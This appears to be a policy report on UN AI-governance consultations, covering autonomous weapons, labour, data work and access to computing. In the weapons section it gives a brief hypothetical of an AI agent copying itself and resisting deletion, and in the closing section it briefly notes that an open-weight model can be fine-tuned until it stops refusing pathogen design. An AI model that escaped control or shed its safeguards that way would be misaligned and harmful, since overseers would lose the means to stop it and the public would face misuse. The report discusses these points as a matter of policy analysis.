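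Concern about AI in nuclear command is difficult to compare by region because the UN attributes it only to "several States". Chile was one of them, which shows that the concern extends beyond countries with nuclear weapons. Its reply called human involvement "particularly crucial" in every action that informs or carries out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Argentina and Austria did not mention nuclear command, though Austria briefly raised biological weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states replied in 2025, all except the United States and North Korea.

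UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. A government could accept this narrow request without giving up any weapons. However, it would not remove the danger from early-warning software, because a president who makes the final decision could still act on a false alarm.

### Control over force and control over a system

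According to Stop Killer Robots, 36 submissions in 2024 supported some standard of human control over autonomous weapons. Respondents could support this without fearing loss of control over AI in general. Human control over the use of force means that a person decides whom or what to attack, while control over an AI system means that people can direct, correct or stop it, whatever it is doing. A landmine kills without anyone choosing the victim, but it works as its makers intended. An AI agent that copies itself to other computers and resists deletion may be out of control without hurting anyone.

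A weapon can escape both kinds of control. The Netherlands suggested prohibiting weapons that can, without human approval, change their own task or goal, including the rules on when they may fire. Suppose an army sends drones to destroy radar stations and lets them choose which stations to hit. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but the drones are still carrying out their orders and will return when recalled. If they start attacking the radar crews in their homes and stop responding to the recall order, the army has also lost control of the drones.

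The conditions for human control that the United Nations collected from governments in 2024 combine two meanings of the term. Some concern the decision to use force, such as having enough information to judge an attack and limiting the types of target. Others would matter just as much for a civilian AI agent, including the ability to change the system's objective and to interrupt or deactivate it.

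Russia rejected "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no basis in law, but said that armies can keep control by being able to change how a weapon operates or switch it off. It defended control over the machine but opposed a rule about who decides to kill. The United States also objected to a focus on "control", which it thought would obscure the real difficulties. South Korea wrote that the law does not always require a particular degree of human involvement.

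Governments were more willing to discuss losing control when the subject was weapons than they were in Geneva in July 2026. Their 2025 replies led the UN to list "loss of human control", particularly over the use of force, among five main concerns. Governments also raised "unintended behaviour" that departs from a system's design. Military officers have long experience of equipment that fails dangerously, and defence ministries employ engineers. So even if a government never mentions loss of control in a forum on civilian AI, its defence ministry may write about it.

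### The votes and the November conference

Most governments continued to support talks on both subjects. In September 2025, 42 states from all five regional groups said they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, but did not say whether the result should be binding. They included France, Italy, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, none of which had clearly asked for a binding treaty in 2024. The 42 also included five African states, more than had replied individually the year before.

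According to Bruun and colleagues, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly in December 2025. Six voted against it: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China and Argentina were among the seven that abstained. A resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with the same opponents except Belarus. South Korea, which had opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, sponsored it with the Netherlands. The resolution committed states only to three days of informal exchanges, planned for June 2026.

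The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but later reversed its position, which Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration. So a government's reply to a consultation in one year can be a poor predictor of its vote in the next.

The decisive meeting on autonomous weapons took place in Geneva in November 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, reports that the talks failed on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. All seven belong to the Western or Latin American groups, but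 more than 100 states wanted a new law.

The parties agreed instead to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that talks will continue until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute the outcome to both Russia and the United States.

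Supporters of a treaty could now turn to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did over landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Either route would probably produce a treaty without Russia or the United States. Finland warned in 2024 that an instrument will have a real effect only if it includes the countries that develop and use such weapons.

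## Labour in the submissions, from lost jobs to data work

Respondents to the UN's 2026 call and speakers in Geneva raised three different concerns about labour. Governments from several regions talked about jobs that AI may replace in their own countries. Civil society groups wrote more about the pay and conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Hardly anyone mentioned the loss of outsourced service work, such as call centres, on which some developing economies depend.

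### Jobs at home

The table shows what eight governments said about jobs in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The quotations come from the United Nations' automatic transcripts *AI opportunities and implications* and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

| Government | Regional group | On jobs | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Asia-Pacific | AI can "displace tasks, widen skill gaps" | Retraining and "credible transitions" to new work |
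| South Korea | Asia-Pacific | Young people are "increasingly worried" about their prospects | Faster work on a social consensus |
| Pakistan | Asia-Pacific | Job losses and other risks fall on "those least able to absorb them" | None specific to jobs |
| Egypt | African | Everyone should share AI's economic benefits fairly | Retraining and "just transition policies" |
| Germany | Western European and Others | "The labour market of the future" needs new answers | A say for workers, among others |
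| Australia | Western European and Others | Some groups face more "automation-driven disruption" | Attention to Indigenous people, women and remote communities |
| United States | Western European and Others | A planned national framework "supports our workers" | None |
| Chile | Latin American and Caribbean | Self-driving machines in mines can improve working conditions | Lifelong and technical education |

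Most of these remarks were a sentence or two in a three-minute speech. The governments that asked for something specific usually asked for training, which each can provide without anyone else's agreement. None of the eight mentioned trade unions or collective bargaining. The European Union's statement did not mention jobs, and Estonia's president, Alar Karis, told the audience that AI tools "are not going to take away your jobs".

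Job losses may also be hard for governments to see at first. A co-founder of AI Safety Asia warned in Geneva that AI could change jobs "before unemployment numbers move". Companies might stop hiring trainees, for example, or expect more from the staff they keep.

Some speakers from developing countries were concerned that their countries might never get the jobs AI creates. The head of Smart Africa, an alliance that works with 42 African countries, said that if Africa only imports AI, "most of the jobs will be created elsewhere". Costa Rica asked whether Latin American countries would build new industries or "remain permanent purchasers of intelligence designed elsewhere". Both complaints are about employment, but someone coding the submissions could reasonably classify them under access, because the speakers wanted the capacity to develop and adapt AI.

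### Work that companies sent abroad

A country can also lose jobs when a company in another country automates. The Philippines is exposed to this risk because well over a million people there work in call centres and back offices, largely for foreign clients. Yet its delegate in Geneva did not mention the industry, even when listing groups at particular risk. The government markets its call centres abroad and may not want to suggest to clients that software could replace them.

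Unions feared that AI would increase outsourcing. The main union text is the *Joint Submission to the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Derechos Digitales (a Latin American digital rights group), Foxglove (a British campaign group), the ILAW Network (a network of labour lawyers) and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). It argues that software for managing workers makes it easier for companies to hand jobs to subcontractors, who pay less and offer fewer protections. It also predicts that AI will operate across borders in an "unregulated global labor marketplace". An office worker in Germany might therefore fear that AI will help send the job to Manila, where people already doing such work fear that AI will replace them.

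The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards, comes closest to the second worry. In the ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026), director-general Gilbert Houngbo asks what AI will do to economies that "have not fully industrialized", a question he regards as largely unresolved. Service work for foreign companies has been one way for such countries to create better-paid jobs without building many factories.

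### People who label data and moderate content

AI developers need people to describe images, compare a chatbot's answers and filter out violent or abusive material. Many of these people are in developing countries and work for contractors or online platforms. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* highlights their "precarious conditions", and the Global Digital Rights Coalition calls their situation "labour exploitation across AI value chains". The ILO's *AI, Digitalisation and the Transformation of Jobs* (2026), which summarises an ILO session in Geneva on 7 July, raises similar concerns. It lists low wages and "psychosocial risks", which include the mental strain of watching disturbing material for hours.

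No government raised data labellers or content moderators in the Geneva session on social and economic implications. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wanted governance to cover AI "from mine to model" and spoke of children working in mines, but did not mention data work. He was answering a question about the environment, so the omission is weak evidence of indifference. The ILO cites research on poor conditions in the data work industry in Kenya and India, but both governments might hesitate to criticise an industry that brings in foreign money.

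Even groups that care about these workers do not always make specific requests on their behalf. The Global South Alliance includes "robust labour protections" in its main message. But its practical proposals for the session where it wanted to discuss labour are environmental reporting and research on AI's harms. Its eight points for the co-chairs' summary do not mention workers' pay or conditions.

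The most concrete step came from outside the Dialogue. On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193, a treaty on work arranged through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions (The Online Citizen, *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy*, 2026). The totals count delegates rather than countries, because employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside governments. The treaty covers online data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi rides and deliveries (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). Governments that join must ensure companies do not wrongly treat employees as self-employed.

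The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and it may not cover moderators who work for ordinary outsourcing companies rather than through platforms. Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, examined the draft before the vote and asked for it to name mental health explicitly, require pay for time spent training and waiting, and limit the confidentiality agreements that stop workers from discussing their conditions or organising. Without pay for waiting, a labeller who waits two hours for tasks and then works for one would earn one hour's pay for three hours.

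### The Global Digital Justice Forum's submission

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that campaigns on behalf of the Global South, sees data work as part of a larger economic injustice. It argues that AI companies take data, natural resources, knowledge and labour from poorer countries while the profits go elsewhere. When answering which issues are missing from the UN's themes, it describes women's "precarious and invisible labour in content moderation, data labelling, and more". It does not mention unemployment or the loss of call-centre work.

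The Forum's first request is that states recognise common but differentiated responsibilities, meaning shared but unequal duties, as the "ground norm", or basic principle, of international AI governance. The principle is best known from the 1992 UN climate convention, which expects developed countries to lead because they produced most past emissions and have more money and technology. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied it strictly by setting binding emission targets only for developed countries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country submits a plan, which can reflect its national circumstances.

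The Forum bases the principle on solidarity and on the need to redress the long-term effects of "extractivism in the digital economy". It does not explain how governments would divide the duties. For data work, Kenya might have to inspect moderators' offices, while the AI company's home country might have to make the company disclose its contractors and compensate workers who became ill. Both governments would have to protect the same workers, but the richer one would bear more of the cost.

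Applying the principle to AI would be harder than applying it to the climate. Governments can measure emissions in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for what one country has taken from another through AI. The climate convention's list of developed countries would also be a poor guide, because it leaves out China, which has some of the world's leading AI companies. Differentiated duties suit payments better than limits on dangerous systems, since a dangerous system from a poor country can do as much damage as one from a rich country.

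Two African governments made related arguments in Geneva. Chad asked for "differentiated collaboration" that takes account of what each nation can do, and Malawi complained that it lacked scale but had to meet "the same high standards". Both argued from limited means, but neither asked rich countries to make up for past extraction, which is the more contentious part of the Forum's case.

The rest of the submission focuses less on labour. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants public financing for a network of AI research centres in the Global South, and changes to international rules on trade, tax and intellectual property. It also wants companies and governments to identify and remedy human rights violations in digital supply chains, which could help data labellers, although this request does not mention them. The Forum criticises safety debates as too friendly to industry but still asks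 for strict safety measures, including compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems are released, audits afterwards, and binding standards in place of companies' voluntary promises.

### What unions and the ILO want

Unions mainly want power over how employers use AI. ITUC and its partners ask that employers negotiate with workers' representatives before introducing an AI system, and tell workers when AI helps decide whom to hire, discipline or dismiss. They use "human oversight" to mean that a person reviews important decisions and hears appeals. The submission gives the example of delivery or warehouse workers who lose a day's wages before anyone checks the software's decision to suspend or fine them. The employer may then blame the company that sold the software, which may blame the employer for misusing it.

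Union demands changed little between the Paris summit and Geneva. At the summit in February 2025, ITUC's deputy general secretary, Eric Manzi, accepted that AI would change work and said the question was "how it is managed", Scoop reported. IndustriALL, a global federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, called for "binding legislation" in a 2025 policy paper and noted that most unions had no collective agreement specifically on AI. In 2026, ITUC and its partners wrote that the Global Digital Compact had "systematically overlooked" labour, and objected to leaving the subject to the ILO alone.

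ITUC and the teachers' federation Education International said that the Geneva meeting's discussion left out the effects of AI on work and the role of collective bargaining, according to Education International's *New United Nations report reveals need for stronger international oversight* (2026). The transcripts support the complaint about bargaining more than the one about work, since many governments mentioned jobs. Some may have avoided the subject of bargaining because they restrict it at home. ITUC's 2026 survey of 151 countries found violations of the right to strike in 87% of them, as reported in Dawn's *Gains generated by AI must benefit workers, says UN* (2026). ITUC campaigns on the issue and sets the survey's criteria, but even if the figure were much lower, many governments would be reluctant to give unions a say over software.

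By contrast, the African technology industry alliance AFICTA (2026) and other business groups treated the labour problem chiefly as a shortage of skills. In a joint statement issued on the first day in Geneva, they offered to help "accelerate inclusive AI adoption at scale".

The ILO has to represent both employers and unions, and its position falls between theirs. Houngbo doubts predictions of mass job scarcity because earlier technologies also created jobs that nobody had foreseen. An ILO article in *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, estimates that one in four workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3% of jobs are at high risk of automation. Such estimates depend on what AI could do when researchers assessed each occupation, and rapid progress since then could make them too low. The ILO supports collective bargaining and considers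 existing labour standards relevant to AI, but it leaves open whether governments need new ones.

### Counting a concern without a box

The UN's form had no box for labour, so a tally by theme would have to use the box for social and economic implications. The Global Digital Justice Forum explained its choice of that theme by citing inequality, dependence on foreign infrastructure, and the loss of languages and cultural memory, without mentioning jobs. ITUC and its partners wrote about almost nothing but labour, yet began their explanation with human rights, transparency and human oversight. A tally could therefore count the Forum as prioritising labour and miss much of the unions' case.

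Searching the text for "labour" would find more mentions but would still mix different concerns together. The CFG submission calls for experts to develop common audit methods for the "labour domain", which could mean checking software that manages workers. The Centre for Communication Governance lists "labour rights" among several issues that cut across the UN's themes. Neither phrase shows that the respondent fears unemployment. A useful count would have separate categories for domestic jobs, outsourced work, data work and software that manages workers. Even then, the results would be hard to compare with those for capacity-building, which respondents could tick as an option.

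### Whether labour could unite regions

Labour could be common ground because every government faces some disruption and has to answer to people who lose work. Germany and Pakistan both raised the subject, despite very different economies. The vote on Convention 193 shows that binding labour standards can attract wide support. Retraining is even easier to agree on, since one country's courses do not harm another's workers, but governments can offer those courses without an international agreement.

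Countries that outsource work and countries that do it have conflicting interests when companies automate that work. Suppose a British bank replaces 500 call-centre workers in Manila with an AI system and hires 30 people in Leeds to supervise it. The Philippine government might want the bank to pay for retraining, but Britain would have little reason to force it to. A British law requiring banks to let customers speak to a person could save jobs in Manila, unless it also required that person to be in Britain.

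Differences in income add to the problem. According to the ILO, many of AI's observed effects are concentrated in economies with advanced digital infrastructure, while many low- and middle-income countries are affected more indirectly. Rich governments may therefore be dealing with job losses at home while some poorer ones are dealing with the loss of foreign contracts. Developing countries' interests also differ. Malawi has no call-centre industry on the scale of the Philippines' to protect, and might welcome cheap AI services that replace Filipino workers.

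Data work offers a better basis for cooperation. If Kenya alone raised moderators' pay, an AI company could move the contract to a cheaper country. A common minimum rate of pay would weaken the threat to move, so countries that compete for this work have a reason to agree on one. AI companies would probably pay more, and their home governments might object, but the cost would be small compared with what leading developers spend on computing.

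Regions could therefore agree on standards for data work, and perhaps on help with retraining. A general promise to protect jobs would not settle whose jobs to protect. The submissions hardly mention outsourced work, so that dispute might not emerge until governments started to negotiate.

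## Access to AI and the capacity to build it

In a submission, "access" to AI may mean any of four things. A health ministry that wants AI to read chest X-rays, for example, could buy a finished product from a foreign company. It could obtain computing power and hospital data and adapt a model itself. It could train doctors, engineers and a regulator who can reject software that misses tuberculosis. It could also ask for a say in how companies build and test these systems, including which patients they test them on.

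A country can have some kinds of AI capacity without others. Its clinics might all have AI software that nobody in the health ministry can evaluate, or it might have a delegate on a standards committee but own no AI chips. Governments put capacity-building first in the UN's 2026 call, but that finding doesn't show which kind of capacity they wanted.

Finished products are the easiest to get. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, although the United Nations Scientific Panel found that use in the Global South lags far behind. Developing countries increasingly ask for the other three. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) predicted that the next divide would be about "the capacity to shape technology".

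### Who has the computing power

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%, according to the United Nations Panel. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and those other countries have nearly four fifths. Per person, the United States therefore had more than 100 times as much of this computing power as those countries had on average.

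These figures count clusters by location, so an American company's data centre in Brazil would count as Brazilian. They also leave out unreported clusters. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance measure control instead. In a joint statement reported in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, they say US and Chinese corporations control over 90% of AI data centre capacity. The totals are similar, but control matters more to a government that fears losing a service, because the owner can switch off a data centre wherever it is.

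The United Nations Panel also counted the notable AI models produced in 2025, finding 59 from US institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. China made about a third of the models with about a seventh of the computing power, which suggests that a country needs more than computing power to build them. Private companies made 91% of the models, so companies make most decisions about safeguards and release. A government could host a large computing cluster and still have no part in those decisions.

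Even a country that builds its own data centre will depend on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the ones used for AI. Language is a separate obstacle. The Panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages have enough speakers online and enough data for AI systems to include them properly, yet developers cover only a small fraction. Hundreds of languages are therefore probably left out mainly for lack of investment.

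### Is exclusion a risk or a missed benefit?

Many respondents describe exclusion as a danger in itself. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which consulted university researchers, start-ups, regulators and others across the continent, told the UN that Africa faces "severe risks of exclusion". African participants at a 2025 meeting considered inclusion "not optional but existential", according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he feared that many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age (UN News, 2026).

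A risk is usually a chance of ending up worse off than now. A clinic that never gets software for reading X-rays, but still diagnoses its patients as well as it did last year, has missed a benefit. Some patients may die who would have lived with the software, but the clinic's care has not become worse.

Exclusion from AI can also cause a country to lose existing jobs. If clothing factories in Bangladesh plan their orders by hand while competitors abroad use AI to deliver faster and more cheaply, buyers will leave and Bangladesh will lose jobs. Dependence on foreign technology creates another risk. A government that runs its tax office on foreign software could lose the service in a trade dispute, and the United Nations Panel refers to the "coercive power" of withdrawing computing support. Such a country has finished products but lacks the means to replace them, so buying more of them would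 increase the risk.

How much countries would lose by missing out on AI is very uncertain. A Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), gives two estimates. The International Monetary Fund thinks AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. This is roughly 0.4% a year, so missing it would be costly but hardly existential. The World Bank has said AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. If that is even half right, the countries left out will fall behind very quickly.

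Some respondents also use "exclusion" to mean harm caused by AI. The Digital Empowerment Foundation has worked on internet access in Indian villages for more than twenty years. Its submission, set out in *Advancing Inclusive, Rights-Based, and Community-Centered AI Governance* (Kanjilal, 2026), reports that people have lost welfare payments because biometric and automated systems failed. AI excluded these people from welfare, and more of the same AI would not help them. The African Observatory on Responsible AI divides its "risks of exclusion" into four categories taken from the African Union's AI strategy. These risks include water use by data centres, distorted elections, cyberattacks, job losses and the displacement of indigenous knowledge. Countries could suffer most of these harms even with excellent access to AI.

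It is fair to call exclusion from AI a risk when a respondent explains what people would lose. The South Centre does this when it warns of growing dependence on foreign systems, some of them trained on developing countries' own data. The word "risk" fits less well when a respondent predicts only slower growth, although a government may reasonably care as much about a large missed benefit as about a moderate loss.

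### What the submissions ask for

The table compares requests from four respondents. The South Centre, the African Observatory and the Digital Empowerment Foundation answered the UN's 2026 call in writing. The first row draws on the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) and its statement in Geneva. The G77's row draws on the statement Uruguay delivered there on behalf of the G77 and China.

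| Respondent | Finished products | Computing power and data | People and regulators | A say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Centre | Open-source AI that countries can adapt | Money for infrastructure; control of national data | Skills; institutions that can test AI | A part in setting standards and safety tests |
| African Observatory | AI suited to local needs | A fund for computing, above all in fragile states | Training for officials and the public | Sessions held in Africa; money for travel |
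| Digital Empowerment Foundation | AI in neglected languages | Fair access to computing and datasets | AI literacy in communities | Communities as "co-architects" of the rules |
| G77 and China | None specific | Voluntary financing; technology transfer | Stronger universities, regulators and public services | A part for every country in developing and governing AI |

All four want trained people and a say, and none mainly wants cheaper chatbots. They differ more on who should receive the help. The South Centre wants governments to remain "the primary actor" in AI regulation, and the G77 insists that states stay at the centre of the UN process. The Digital Empowerment Foundation wants village-level consultations and ways for people to complain about automated decisions. A programme that gave computing power to ministries would meet much of the South Centre's request, but it might also help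 a welfare office automate the kind of decisions the Foundation objects to.

The respondents also differ on whether to make rich countries and companies share what they have. The South Centre wants governments to mandate technology transfer. The G77 calls technology transfer an "integral" part of cooperation but asks only for voluntary financing. The Global Digital Compact uses the same term (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*), so the G77 was repeating what its members had already agreed with richer states. A bloc of more than 130 countries, some of them rich enough to be asked to pay, would also find it hard to unite behind a compulsory scheme.

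The African Union's position appears mostly in other organisations' submissions. The South Centre describes the Union's continental strategy as an attempt to align national data rules and share infrastructure among African countries. The African Observatory on Responsible AI supports that strategy but reports that continental frameworks often lack a clear, enforceable mandate. Projects start from nothing, run out of money and collapse, and the next one repeats the cycle. The Observatory suggests pooling funds in an existing body such as Smart Africa or creating a permanent institution, because more money alone would not fix this.

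Small states have more reason than most to stress the fourth kind of access, because few of them could afford to build leading models. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI must have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped to launch in July 2026, brings the leaders of small states such as Togo, Namibia and Iceland together with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This priority concerns internet connections more than influence over how companies build AI.

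### Differences inside the Global South

The ITU's 2025 report covers participants' views by region, and its African chapter is mostly about being left out of AI. Participants wanted regional computing centres, a single African market for AI services, and language models trained on some of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. The head of Smart Africa argued that without such models Africans would be "writing in someone else's future", according to the ITU. Zimbabwe's minister wanted to customise AI for local needs, which may cost far less than training a large model from scratch.

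The African chapter is partly inconsistent. Participants called for sovereignty and rejected "passive dependency", but ITU also reports that a technology's origin does not matter to Africa if it improves people's lives. The chapter describes the data of a growing population as an asset that could attract large technology companies, whereas the South Centre objects that companies already take such data without paying. A country could hold both views if it had the laws and staff to negotiate a price for its data.

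The short chapter on Asia does not mention exclusion. Singapore's representatives described paying strict attention to risky uses, such as healthcare and finance, and regulating other uses lightly. ITU reports that Southeast Asian countries were working on shared principles and that China stressed open standards and digital infrastructure. Although Singapore belongs to the G77, its problem is how to regulate AI that it already has. Each chapter summarises a few speakers in two pages or less, so the chapters show that such differences exist but not how common each view is.

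Speeches at the UN in September 2026 show further differences. Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five in 2022, Dunya News reported. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable products. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa linked AI to the minerals they export, Jahangir and Hendrix note, and the Congolese prime minister mentioned cobalt in particular. Their minerals give these countries something to bargain with, which Barbados lacks.

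India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and promised to make AI part of its partnerships with the Global South. It could therefore supply the access that its neighbours request. Nigeria's vice-president rejected "paranoia" about AI and listed its uses in health, schools and farming. A South Centre brief, listed on the organisation's *AI Governance* page, compared speeches from that week and found the Global South more optimistic about AI than the Global North. This optimism is consistent with the demand for access, since countries have more reason to seek a technology they expect to benefit from.

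### What China offers

China has made capacity-building the centre of its AI diplomacy. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal for more international cooperation on capacity-building. Governments can cite the resolution as an agreed text, though it is not legally binding. The South Centre twice asked the Global Dialogue to help carry it out.

A year later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement to establish it by the end of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai, according to Tanner and colleagues. More than three quarters of the G77 had not signed, even if all 29 signatories belonged to the bloc. At the same conference, China released a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems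 and security.

China also helped to set up a UN-backed network of AI training and research centres, which opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Fudan University's Chinese-language account, *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), describes how a centre at the university led the preparations with institutions from Senegal and India. Signatories included institutions from Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the African Union. The members plan to share courses and widen access to open computing and data. Fudan's centre led the temporary secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules, so China gained influence over the network as well as offering help through it. Fudan has an interest in stressing its own role, but the presence of Germany and India suggests that members did not regard the network as a Chinese bloc.

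The United States has its own partnerships, including Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. The newest included Chile, Costa Rica, Panama, Kazakhstan and El Salvador, whose UN ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue. Kazakhstan also joined the UN-backed network that China helped prepare. Many governments seem willing to accept support from both the United States and China.

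China joined the G77 in complaining that computing power and models remain "highly concentrated", although it has more of both than any country except the United States. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes other countries as choosing between proprietary US systems and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open weights remove one form of dependence, because the developer cannot take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. The ministry would still need chips to run it and would depend on the developer to release the next version openly.

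Chatham House suggests that countries pool their computers and experts. It cites the European Union's plans, Brazil's support for joint research with Latin American and African partners, and an African project to build models in African languages and charge for services in local currencies. Together, these countries could afford equipment that none could buy alone, though they would still depend on Nvidia.

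### The Global Fund for AI

In the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres set out ways to pay for basic AI capacity. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no AI strategy, to tier 4, where they can train large models themselves. The proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Each country would get a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries.

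The fund's goal is modest. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed countries, are landlocked or are small islands. If the fund shared its money equally among them, each would receive about $11 million to $33 million. That could pay for a national AI centre and a few dozen trained officials, but it is far less than training a leading model costs. The fund would mainly help countries adapt existing systems and judge which ones to buy.

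The poorest countries need public money or donations because investors expect too little return. The Global Digital Justice Forum similarly argues that companies avoid the "high-risk, low-return projects" that basic infrastructure requires. African leaders announced a $60 billion fund in 2025, but the United Nations report found that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from. Even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still receive nothing.

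Donations from governments and philanthropists would form the core of the fund. Guterres's report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would need $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. The report compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But airlines took almost twenty years to collect that sum, and several governments made the charge compulsory, whereas technology companies could decline to donate.

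UN News reported that Guterres later adopted $3 billion as the target and called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is small compared with what companies spend on AI, so the difficulty is finding someone willing to pay. In July 2026, a year after the financing report, Guterres still had to present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The Global South Alliance (2026) wants the Dialogue to build on the proposal.

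Regional lenders may act sooner than the UN can reach agreement. Whitehead (2026) reported in October, in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have begun to carry out their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries. But such projects leave out the small states outside Africa that the Global Fund would cover.

### Does more access do good?

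Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab objected that the Geneva meeting treated wider access as good in itself. In their article for the Global Network Initiative, they also argue that treating limited access as a deficit makes more AI the obvious remedy, so nobody has to ask whether AI works in a development project. They add that critics made the same complaint about earlier UN programmes that relied on digital technology to drive development.

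Some projects do work. The United Nations Panel cites a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness. It succeeded partly because a care network already existed to treat the people the software identified. In a district with no eye doctors, the same software would have produced diagnoses but little treatment. In November 2026, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found documented benefits from AI designed for specific tasks in health and farming, and concluded that countries can build useful capacity without developing the most advanced models.

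Many supporters of access also accept part of the objection. The South Centre told the Geneva meeting that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". The African Observatory on Responsible AI complains of a "pilot culture" in which trials seldom become lasting services, and asks for procedures to shut down AI tools that fail. The Internet Governance Forum's policy network on AI (PNAI, 2026) warns that AI adoption in the Global South is outpacing oversight and that capacity-building must not enable surveillance.

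The objection is strongest against finished products. A health ministry under pressure to modernise may buy an unreliable system because a donor pays for it, and the supplier profits whether or not the system helps patients. The objection also applies to computing power, since a government can use the same machines to study crop disease or to search camera footage for protesters. A fund could forbid this surveillance but would struggle to check whether governments complied.

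The objection is weak against training regulators, because a country needs regulators to refuse a bad product. Aneja and Gupta want the UN to help regulators with standards for buying AI and ways to report incidents, which is also capacity-building. Their argument is a good reason to pay for people who can test AI before paying for large amounts of it, but it does not show that poorer countries should have less AI.

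### Does more access spread danger?

Wider access could also give more people the means to do great harm. If a developer releases an open-weight model that can help design a pathogen but refuses to, someone could download it, train it a little further until it stops refusing, and run it on private computers. The developer could not see this happen or take the model back. The United Nations Panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. Each new large cluster of chips is also another place where someone could train or run a dangerous system.

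This conflicts directly with the South Centre's request for more open-source AI. The Panel recognises the advantages of open weights, which let a country keep sensitive data at home and adapt a model to its own languages. But it considers it important to address the security gap between open and closed models as open ones become capable of threatening national infrastructure.

Supporters of access can reply that most of their requests do not involve the most dangerous systems. A crop-disease model, a dataset in Wolof or a course for regulators would be of almost no use to a terrorist. The Panel expects national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models, but finds that better access to computing power, regional development and wider language coverage would make lagging countries less dependent. Governments could therefore restrict a small number of models without restricting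 AI in general.

Training for regulators could even reduce the danger, because the Panel found that the Global South is less able to contain attacks and that models are less safe in languages with little training data. The UN Innovation Network notes that countries can check for these safety problems themselves by using test questions written with native speakers. A developer that tests only in English might miss them.

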